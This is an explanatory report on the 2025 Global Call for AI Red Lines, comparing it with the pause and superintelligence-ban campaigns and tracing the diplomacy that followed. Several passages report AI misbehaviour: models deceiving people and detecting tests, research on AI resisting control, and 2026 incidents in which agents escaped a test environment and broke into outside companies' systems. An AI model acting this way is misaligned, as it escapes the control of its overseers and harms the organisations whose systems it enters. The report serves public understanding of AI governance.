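# The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines and the demands for a pause or a ban

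## What did the Global Call ask for, and who was asking for more?

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is an open letter asking governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on limits that artificial intelligence (AI) should never be allowed to cross. Three organisations launched it on 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the United Nations General Assembly. Other campaigners share most of the organisers' fears but think such limits are not enough. Some want to pause the development of more capable AI systems, while others want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

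### The letter and its launch

*Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the text on the campaign's website, consists of three short paragraphs and a one-sentence request. The signatories first acknowledge that AI could greatly improve human wellbeing. They then list the dangers they see in its current course: engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of large numbers of people, including children, threats to national and international security, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. The list is broad enough to give both an economist worried about jobs and a virologist worried about pathogens a reason to sign. In the same paragraph, the signatories say that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities. The campaigns against superintelligence start from the same premise but demand more.

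The letter's second paragraph is about human control. The signatories write that some advanced systems have already behaved in deceptive and harmful ways, yet are gaining more autonomy to act and decide in the world. Many experts, including people at the forefront of development, expect meaningful control to become harder within years if nobody intervenes. In the questions and answers below the letter, the organisers cite work by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) on AI systems resisting control, and forecasts from a 2024 Google DeepMind safety evaluation. The median expert in those forecasts expected AI to be able to copy itself across the internet without human help by 2027.

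The Global Call urges governments "to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" and to have it operational, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The signatories want "clear and verifiable red lines" that build on existing international frameworks and on promises AI companies have already made, so that every provider of advanced AI is held to the same thresholds. A threshold here is a measured level of capability or risk at which a rule takes effect.

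Read literally, that last sentence means that working, enforceable limits must be in place within fifteen months. In their own answers, the organisers describe a more gradual process. They imagine enforcement at several levels, with a binding treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and a technical verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. For the end of 2026, however, they name only two possible outcomes, both of them first steps that would not by themselves prohibit anything. The General Assembly could take up a resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or ministers from a group of willing states could issue a joint statement opening talks on a treaty.

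The organisers are the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit that advises policymakers and does technical research; The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit founded in 2014; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society led the work, with help from twenty partner organisations. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the letter in a speech at UN headquarters. In *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check 'Unprecedented Dangers'*, Media Rights Agenda, whose executive director signed the letter, says Ressa spoke at the opening of High-Level Week, when heads of state and government address the UN General Assembly.

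More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by then. The campaign's launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists nine former heads of state or ministers and ten Nobel laureates among them. Signatories included former Irish president Mary Robinson, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. By July 2026 the campaign counted over 300 people and over 90 organisations. These numbers are small for a petition because the organisers invite signatures only from people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", and they review each one.

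The signatories from industry and from China matter more than the total number, since an agreement would have to bind companies in both the United States and China. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, both signed. The Chinese signatories include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Z.ai, a company that develops large AI models. No leading American developer signed as an organisation, so the support from inside those companies comes from individuals.

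### What the terms mean

The organisers define a red line as a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that they judge too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. A use red line limits what people may do with AI. For example, no government may let an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A behaviour red line limits what an AI system itself may do or be able to do. One example would prohibit companies from building a system capable of copying itself without explicit human authorisation. Both examples come from a longer list that the organisers offer as illustration, without endorsing any item.

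A pause is a temporary halt to developing more capable AI systems. For example, governments could order every laboratory not to train anything stronger than today's best model for six months. A prohibition of superintelligence bans the development of only that kind of AI, in most proposals until stated conditions are met. Under such a ban, a company could still sell software that reads medical scans, but it could not build a single system that outperforms every doctor, lawyer and engineer.

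The proposals differ in who would have to change course and how soon. A pause would immediately interrupt the main business of every leading AI company. Red lines would restrict only those approaching a forbidden use or ability. The disruption from a prohibition on superintelligence would depend on how far short of superintelligence the authorities set the limit.

### The groups that want more

The demand for a pause is older than the Global Call. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before. They wanted the pause to be verifiable but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, did not explain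 how to verify it. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI added that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue.

The institute's page *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810 signatures for the letter, but it did not produce a pause. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded FLI, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had never expected the companies to stop, because their executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". The organisers of the Global Call addressed governments from the start.

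PauseAI grew up in the months after that letter. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, and it is now an international network of volunteers who protest and lobby. Its demand is the most detailed of those in circulation. In the version of October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asks for a halt to training any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, and gives three tests for "more powerful", any one of which is enough:

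- the model has more than 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations;
- its developers expect its capabilities to exceed those of GPT-4.

The halt would not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. A new international agency would approve large training runs and decide which models companies may release. Inspectors could look for forbidden training by tracking chips, monitoring energy use and visiting data centres. PauseAI wants every UN member state to sign the treaty, but it also urges individual countries, especially the United States, to act without waiting for the rest.

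The pause would end once developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI accepts that this may never happen. It writes that if nobody can make AI reliably pursue the aims its makers intend, nobody should ever train these systems, and the pause becomes a permanent ban. By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had changed its headline demand to a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems", which is no longer tied to a model from 2023.

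The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. Its leaders have concluded that further AI development will, by default, end in human extinction, so they want a global treaty to halt it before anyone creates superintelligence. Aaron Scher of MIRI presented the proposal in an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* An international body would monitor AI work around the world, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research. The restriction on research goes beyond the core of PauseAI's plan, which includes limits on publishing new training methods only as a long-term option. Scher described the proposal as work in progress and acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell dangerous AI projects from harmless ones. MIRI later developed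 the proposal into a draft treaty.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made a different demand on 22 October 2025, one month after the Global Call. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement is one sentence long and doesn't give a date, set a threshold or say who would enforce the prohibition.

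More than 700 people had signed by the day of publication, AFP reported in *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who had all signed the Global Call, were among them. The signatories also had a political range that the earlier letter lacked, including both Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Prince Harry and Meghan, Richard Branson, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the Vatican's AI adviser Paolo Benanti signed too. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, soon reported more than 50,000 signatures. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 134,015. That total is a poor measure of the two campaigns' relative strength, because the institute accepts signatures from the general public.

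Accounts differ on how strict the demand is. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) treated it as a ban. In the launch release, which FLI republished as Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), Russell said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," and described it as simply a requirement for adequate safety measures. The wording only partly supports his reading, because it also requires public buy-in, which is not a safety measure. A system that every scientist considered safe would remain illegal until the public accepted it.

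The statement and the release also define superintelligence differently. The statement's definition requires AI to outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the release's requires only "most". A regulator enforcing a ban under the release's definition would have to step in considerably earlier.

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, presses lawmakers for the same kind of prohibition. In 2023 its founder, Andrea Miotti, and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train advanced AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a scholarly review, cites both that plan and PauseAI's. In March 2026 ControlAI joined FLI and PauseAI in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Campaigners also circulate the declaration through Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*. It repeats the two conditions of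 FLI's statement almost word for word, and also rules out AI systems designed to replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. These added prohibitions are effectively behaviour red lines, so the groups that want more than the Global Call also want the kind of limit it proposes.

The demand has since reached legislatures. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom. The bill that US Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled on 23 September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A permanent ban is stricter than the one in FLI's statement, which could be lifted.

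FLI added a narrower and more urgent request five days later. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), its director of policy, Mark Brakel, called on countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. He also asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China.

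The table below compares the three demands, using PauseAI's proposal for the pause and FLI's statement for the prohibition. MIRI's treaty has no row of its own because it combines a halt to large training runs with a ban on superintelligence.

| Demand | What is forbidden | When it takes effect | What would lift it | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines (Global Call) | Specific uses and behaviours, which governments have yet to choose | By the end of 2026 | Nothing; the limits hold under any circumstances | Governments, perhaps starting with a willing group |
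| Pause (PauseAI) | Training the most powerful general AI systems | At once in any willing country; worldwide under a treaty | Knowing how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control | All UN member states, for the worldwide pause |
| Prohibition of superintelligence (FLI) | Developing superintelligence | No date given | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public buy-in | Not specified |

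## How was the demand kept minimal, and why?

The organisers cut the text of the Global Call so that even hostile governments could accept its request. The letter names no red line and does not mention extinction or superintelligence. It builds on promises that governments and companies had already made. Segerie explained most of these choices after the launch, in replies to readers on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write.

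### The least that rivals could accept

In the FAQ on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website, the organisers describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree, because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. Welle (2025) reported in The Verge that Segerie made the same argument to reporters on launch day, saying that if nations cannot yet agree on what they want to do with AI, they must at least agree on what AI must never do. Agreeing on goals would require governments to share values and divide the gains from AI, whereas a prohibition requires only that they fear the same outcome.

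On LessWrong, Segerie gave three reasons why CeSIA had chosen red lines over other policies. Rival states can accept them, as they accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War. Research institutes, think tanks and campaign groups endorse them more widely than other proposals. Most AI companies had already committed to the principle at a summit in Seoul. These are mainly reasons to expect agreement, and they don't show that red lines would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Segerie conceded in the same comment that existing red lines were mostly too vague to implement.

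At launch, the FAQ's historical examples were treaties that rivals had signed together, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. By July 2026 the organisers had added the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017, which smaller powers and civil society groups achieved even though the largest military powers refused to join. The newer examples support a different strategy. A treaty that the strongest states reject goes beyond the lowest common denominator, and it would have little force against companies based in those states.

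### Why the letter names no red line

The letter itself calls for governments to forbid something without specifying what. Critics found this close to meaningless. Segerie answered that including a specific line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project", presumably because each named line would have reduced the number of signatures. He also admitted that the core team was too unsure of the wording. He thought some of the versions they considered would have done more harm than good, and he wanted a dedicated negotiation to settle the text.

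In September 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring or deploying prohibited weapons. A critic pointed out in the comments on *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, Segerie's page of short posts, that existing models had already crossed this line because they gave at least a little help with biological weapons. A government that took this wording literally would have to ban those models at once. Segerie replied that the campaign had not advocated this line, and that some red lines were useless or even harmful.

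*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), a companion article on the OECD's AI policy website, says a usable definition requires policymakers and experts to first mark out behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely unacceptable. They then work through cases to narrow the grey area between them, until developers can test whether a system will cross the line. "Power-seeking" is hard to define this way because an AI system might acquire more computing power only to finish a harmless task for its user. The article tentatively defines it as an action that leaves the system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future, which would arguably also cover an assistant that installs a useful program. Copying is easier to define because it consists of identifiable actions.

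An article from the World Economic Forum (2025) recommends that a red line be clear and that it hold across contexts, countries and times. Crossing it should also be so harmful that society plainly regards doing so as unacceptable. Few sentences short enough for an open letter would meet all of those conditions.

Segerie accepts that any threshold will be partly arbitrary. In the nuclear and aviation industries, he wrote, regulators set a tolerable chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000 per year, and could have added or removed a zero. He thinks the important thing is to have a threshold. He would have the treaty state each prohibition in general terms and leave the measurements to a technical body, which would update them as the science advances. This would make the treaty easier to sign but move much of the hard bargaining to the technical body.

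Scientists had already shown that they could agree on specific lines. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between researchers from China and the West, brought Bengio, Hinton, Yao and others to Beijing. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the two-day event. The resulting text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has five lines. No AI system should:

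- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to do any of these things.

Many people signed both texts, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* (2025) noted. The Global Call is therefore more limited than what some of its best-known signatories had already said in public. In exchange, its organisers attracted a broader group, adding former heads of state, economists and human rights advocates to the scientists. The general wording also allowed people with reservations to sign. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long been sceptical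 of claims about rapid AI progress, signed although he could not fully endorse the word "soon" in the warning that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities. He explained in *AI red lines* (2025) that he signed because the world had let too much slide and done too little to face the risks.

### Extinction and superintelligence

The organisers hesitated over whether to mention human extinction. They left the word out, Segerie wrote, because it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They warned instead that people may lose meaningful control of AI, meaning that they could no longer correct or stop it. Segerie called loss of control "the precursor to most worst-case scenarios, including extinction". A minister can therefore support measures against it without taking a position on whether AI could kill everyone. Early trials with signatories also suggested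 that policymakers and the public would find loss of control more concrete.

Segerie's later account of his meetings with officials helps explain this caution. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he ranks policymakers on a scale from those who merely know that serious people see a big problem to those who push for safety even at some personal sacrifice. His median meeting with a senior policymaker starts below the bottom of the scale. If the letter had been about extinction, such policymakers would have been asked to endorse an idea they had barely encountered.

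The organisers removed the word only from the text that politicians had to sign. The companion article on the OECD's website argues that humanity should not have to accept a substantial risk of extinction because developers do not fully understand their own technology. The Beijing scientists had written of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

The absence of superintelligence from the FAQ's examples is harder to explain, because the letter's second sentence warns that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities. A reader asked on LessWrong whether the organisers had avoided the subject to win signatures. Segerie agreed that superintelligence mattered, but answered that governments also need a line on the systems that would come before it, which is why the list includes self-improvement. His reply doesn't explain why superintelligence could not be on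 the list too. In another comment he called superintelligence "very blurry", but he thought the same of many behaviour red lines and still wanted governments to draw them.

Another reason is political. In the discussion under *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026), Segerie agreed with a reader that ideally the world would pause right now, but added that a red line set in the future is more politically acceptable than one for today. Governments can promise to stop at a distant point without immediately confronting any company.

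At the launch briefing, Stuart Russell, whose research centre co-organised the call, went further than its text. He told reporters that companies could comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", according to Welle. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work, so it would arrive before superintelligence. Russell interprets the call as containing a conditional ban on the most ambitious AI projects, but its text doesn't commit the other signatories to that.

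### The agreements behind the examples

The organisers also kept the demand small by building on what others had already accepted, which makes a proposal safer for officials to support. Segerie (2026), in *The invisible side of AI governance*, describes telling policymakers that they can push for a measure without political risk because another official document already uses the same framing.

The FAQ applies this method unevenly. Of its ten examples, five refer to an earlier agreement or treaty.

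| Example in the FAQ | Earlier agreement it refers to | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI control of nuclear launches or critical command decisions | US–China understanding (2024) | The two heads of state |
| No weapons that kill people without meaningful human control | None | – |
| No social scoring or mass surveillance with AI | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | All 193 UNESCO member states |
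| No AI that passes for a human without disclosure | None | – |
| No AI-generated child sexual abuse material or hidden manipulation of minors | None | – |
| No manipulation of large populations by AI more persuasive than human experts | None | – |
| No uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure | None | – |
| No deployment of AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction | Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions | The states that joined them |
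| No AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation | Beijing scientists' statement (2024) | Leading scientists from China and the West |
| No AI that people cannot switch off immediately if they lose control of it | Universal Guidelines for AI (2018) | Hundreds of experts and dozens of civil society groups |

Governments have agreed to only three of these precedents. The weapons conventions are the firmest, since they are already binding and a red line would apply them to a new tool. The body that oversees the chemical weapons ban began listing possible misuses of AI in a March 2026 report. The US–China understanding and the UNESCO recommendation have no legal force. The US–China understanding is also narrower than the example it supports, because the two heads of state agreed that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, while the FAQ also covers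 other critical command-and-control decisions.

The last two examples in the table deal most directly with loss of control, and no government has agreed to either of the texts behind them. The nearest thing to official support in FAR.AI's account is the enthusiastic response from senior Chinese officials when the scientists presented their statement in Beijing. Segerie recalls that UNESCO's working group on red lines left a similar gap, drafting a report that covered uses of AI but not AI behaviours, and that CeSIA had to push back and write the missing section. So far, states agree mostly on limits to how people use AI, while campaigners against superintelligence worry more about what AI may do on its own.

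The organisers also softened some of the lines in the IDAIS Beijing statement. That statement would forbid an AI system to improve itself without human approval "and assistance". The FAQ requires only authorisation, and only for significant improvements, so a company could approve a project and then let its AI build a stronger successor without human help. The Beijing statement would also rule out any system able to carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, whereas the FAQ prohibits only the "uncontrolled release" of such systems, which would allow a laboratory to build one and keep it.

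The FAQ's list omits the Beijing lines on power-seeking and deception. One likely reason is that power-seeking is hard to define. The termination example, however, is stricter than its source, the Universal Guidelines, which oblige people to shut down a system once they can no longer ensure meaningful control. The FAQ would forbid developers to build a system that people could not shut down.

The list has grown since September 2025, when it had eight examples. The organisers later added children's safety and superhuman persuasion, and expanded the example on cyberattacks. The longer version singles out three dangers:

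- AI that lets novices trick large numbers of people into giving up their login details;
- autonomous attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure;
- AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

These changes followed a series of workshops in which the organisers worked on the definitions they had postponed. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) covers one of these, a London conference with more than 140 participants. According to the FAQ, participants in every workshop independently identified the same six areas of risk. The two new examples address two of these areas, mass manipulation and children's safety, but the list of examples still omits superintelligence. The addition on children goes beyond prohibition by requiring developers of AI for children to assess its effects on children's rights before release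 and monitor it continuously afterwards, which is closer to ordinary product regulation than to a red line.

### The Seoul commitments

The corporate promises in the letter come mainly from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Leading AI companies pledged there to set thresholds at which they would consider a model's severe risks intolerable unless adequately reduced. According to the companion article on the OECD's website, twenty organisations signed these Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In a separate statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to identify thresholds that advanced systems must not cross without effective safeguards.

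Each company decides for itself what counts as intolerable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model would reach the highest level of danger, "critical", if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's policy is then to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

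The organisers see such policies as half of an agreement, because the companies have accepted in principle that they should stop at some point. Governments could then harmonise the thresholds and make them compulsory. But nothing in the Seoul pledge prevents a company from setting its thresholds too high or failing to set any, and a cautious company then falls behind a careless one. Iliadis told reporters at the launch that the companies' own policies "fall short for real enforcement", Welle reported.

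Segerie made the case in detail in May 2026, using OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement. One of its two triggers is a model that speeds up AI progress to five times the 2024 pace for several months. If "several" means six, the world would see about two and a half years of progress, which he rounds up to three, before OpenAI had to stop. Anthropic used a factor of two. Segerie found no definition precise enough to measure the speed-up. He also found that self-improvement was the only tracked risk for which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 report listed no outside evaluator. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable protection. That clause is the strongest evidence for the organisers' argument, because it allows competition to weaken the safety policy.

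In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. Several experts said the models appeared to have reached the "critical" level at which OpenAI had promised to pause, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The promise had some effect, since OpenAI suspended some of its training in August, but the company itself judged how much to suspend and when its safeguards were adequate. The vagueness of the red lines had helped Segerie collect signatures but now hindered him, and in *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform* he wrote that it was time to state them more clearly, along with the conditions for lifting a pause.

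Companies have continued to make voluntary promises. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security and promised shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). CeSIA said the text lacked effective enforcement.

### What the organisers did not cut

The organisers kept the list of prohibitions open, but in the FAQ of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* they name three pillars for any future treaty: a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent body to oversee how states carry out the agreement. Iliadis said at the launch that the world would eventually need a global institution "with teeth". The letter also kept its deadline of the end of 2026. The organisers argue that delay would leave less technical and political room to intervene.

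When a reader raised the history of the Biological Weapons Convention, Segerie replied that the organisers knew it and had included enforcement and verification in the text because of it. The convention, one of the organisers' examples of rivals cooperating, had no means of checking compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing.

These provisions are much more demanding than the prohibitions. A government can easily declare that AI should never launch nuclear weapons. Accepting inspections would mean opening its leading AI companies to a body that its rivals help run.

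The companion article on the OECD's website adds a requirement that would affect developers even more. Before releasing a system, they would have to show with high confidence that it will not cross a behaviour red line, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must prove that a serious accident is extremely unlikely. Developers of many current large language models probably could not do this, according to the article, and would then have to redesign their systems. Welle reported that Russell drew the same conclusion at the launch, telling reporters that AI companies would have to switch to technology designed to be safe from the outset.

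## Was an agreement by the end of 2026 achievable, and what has been agreed?

Governments will almost certainly miss the organisers' deadline. As of 5 December 2026, there was no international agreement on AI red lines. Since the campaign began, the most that states had agreed on any single line was to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. Enforceable limits within fifteen months were never realistic. In their plan for 2026, the organisers asked only for a resolution or joint statement that would open the way to negotiations. Willing states could have achieved that without the United States.

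### Why the organisers chose 2026

The organisers argue that the opportunity for effective action is shrinking while the risk of cross-border harm is rising sharply. In the FAQ of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, they cite the companies' own assessments. In 2025 Anthropic rated the risk of biological misuse from its newest models as medium, and OpenAI rated its own as high. The organisers add that AI may soon program better than any human, which would speed up AI development.

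Their most specific evidence is the Google DeepMind forecast of when AI could copy itself across the internet, with an earliest date of late 2025 and a median of 2027. An agreement in force by the end of 2026 would come just before that median. An agreement to begin negotiating, which is all the organisers planned for 2026, would probably come too late. The forecasts therefore support the letter's wording better than the organisers' timetable.

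Events in 2026 made the urgency easier to believe. The OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment in July then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, as Stanciuc reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. The incidents support the organisers' broader claim that control gets harder as systems improve, although breaking into a company's systems is different from an AI copying itself across the internet.

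Urgency does not make diplomacy faster, and the organisers had already underestimated how long it would take to finish the letter, a much smaller task. Segerie recalled that some of his team expected to finish it within ten days of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He expected it to take longer, but his own estimate was also too short by an order of magnitude. The letter did not appear until late September, although no government had to sign it.

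### A route that ends where negotiations begin

The organisers set out five steps, which they describe as complementary pathways:

1. A group of willing countries, perhaps from the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, would promote red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.
2. The UN's new scientific panel on AI would publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable, with help from the OECD.
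3. States would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, turning the companies' Seoul promises into shared thresholds.
4. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance would consult scientists, civil society and industry, and record a set of red lines in an outcome document in Geneva in July 2026.
5. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly resolution or the ministerial statement would open the way to treaty negotiations.

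Even after complete success, negotiators would still have had to agree on a text, and parliaments would have had to ratify it. Governments would then have had to pass national laws and set up the inspection body that the organisers want. The letter sets the same deadline for all of these steps. By that standard, the campaign will have failed on 31 December, whereas a single resolution would have met the goal in the FAQ.

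Descriptions of the request also varied from the first day. In the launch-day article on the OECD's website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the request is for an "international political agreement", which would be a joint commitment without legal force. The English text on the campaign's website, in versions from February and July 2026, has "international agreement", which covers both political commitments and treaties. The launch release from the Global Call for AI Red Lines also uses that phrase, but includes a warning about going without "binding international rules". Journalists used the stronger wording, as in Jackson's *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (2025). The difference affects the timetable, because ministers can adopt a political agreement at one summit, while a treaty has to be ratified.

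Two of the five steps also depended on institutions that had barely started work. The president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, launched the Global Dialogue three days after the Global Call. She said in her *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (2025) that its objective was to give every country a voice in shaping AI. She worried about the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, rules that lag behind the technology, and its energy use. She quoted Maria Ressa, who had just announced the Global Call, on the importance of facts, but did not mention red lines. The Call's organisers hoped that a forum designed to include everyone would produce a list of prohibitions within ten months.

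### What the precedents show

As evidence that agreement is possible, the organisers cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which states negotiated and ratified at the height of the Cold War. The physicist Anthony Aguirre made a similar comparison on a panel with Segerie and Iliadis at the UN in September 2025. According to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, he recalled that countries had come together to prevent the worst outcomes of nuclear technology and said diplomacy "can do wonders".

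The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor precedent for an agreement on AI red lines. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. Both promised not to develop biological weapons, but the convention had no means of checking compliance. A reader of the organisers' LessWrong announcement, *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, quoted a historical account of what followed. The United States had already destroyed its offensive weapons. It did not press for inspections, partly because it expected the Soviets to refuse and partly because its intelligence agencies had little fear of a Soviet biological attack. President Nixon privately called the convention a "jackass treaty". The Soviet Union denied having a biological weapons programme, but began a massive secret expansion of it immediately after signing and later used genetic engineering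 to make new varieties of pathogens.

After the Cold War, researchers asked former Soviet biologists why their country had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. Some said they had gathered from intelligence officers that the Americans were probably cheating too, since a treaty without verification otherwise seemed pointless. The lack of inspections may therefore have helped cause the violation as well as hide it. Wikipedia did not confirm every detail of this account, but the Soviet violation is well established.

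In reply, Segerie pointed to the letter's demand for verification and said that an inspection agency for AI companies would already help tremendously. He said he would see whether he could add a caveat to the FAQ. The July 2026 version still presents the convention as proof that hostile states can cooperate and leaves out the Soviet programme. The organisers did add the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all.

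The chemical convention is the better model for what the letter requests, but negotiators worked on it for more than a decade, and it took effect only in 1997, after the Cold War had ended. Rivals have sometimes agreed fairly quickly on a prohibition, but agreeing on one they could verify has taken much longer. A deadline of fifteen months pushes governments towards a prohibition without verification, like the one the Soviet Union broke.

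Checking compliance may also be harder with AI than with chemicals. An inspector can weigh a stockpile, but a red line on AI behaviour concerns what a system would do in situations that may not have arisen yet. In UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, Bengio describes tests in which advanced models could deceive people and tell when someone was testing them. A model may therefore behave well in front of an inspector but differently elsewhere.

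The organisers also cite the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, the High Seas Treaty and the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning. The declaration is the closest match for the General Assembly resolution they hoped for, but it has no legal force.

Another LessWrong reader raised a difficulty that the list of treaties does not address. Governments agreed that they needed rules on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because they had seen what such weapons do. Nothing comparable had happened with AI by September 2025, and the reader feared that damage would build up slowly, as with climate change. The incidents of 2026 partly provided a comparable example. They brought company executives to the Security Council but did not produce a treaty.

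### The first year's diplomacy

Bengio presented the call to the Security Council during a debate on AI in the same week as the launch. Segerie wrote in a summary of the session on LessWrong that almost all the members favoured regulating AI or setting red lines, and that diplomats had never discussed the idea so openly at such a high level.

The statements he quotes suggest a narrower agreement. France opposed letting autonomous weapons make life-and-death decisions. China wanted to prevent weapons that operate without human intervention, and Guterres asked for a legally binding ban on them by 2026. Diplomats had already been discussing that red line on use for more than a decade. Only China's insistence that AI "remains under human control" came close to addressing the danger of losing control of advanced systems, and it was too general to identify a prohibited behaviour.

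The United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI. Segerie pointed out that this did not mean it rejected every international norm. Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI verification system to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. Such a system would use AI to check compliance and might fix the convention's long-standing lack of verification, but it would place no limit on AI itself.

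At the end of 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, four of the Security Council's fifteen members, issued a joint statement on AI and international security that did not prohibit anything. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes it as recognising both AI's potential for peace and significant risks from irresponsible use.

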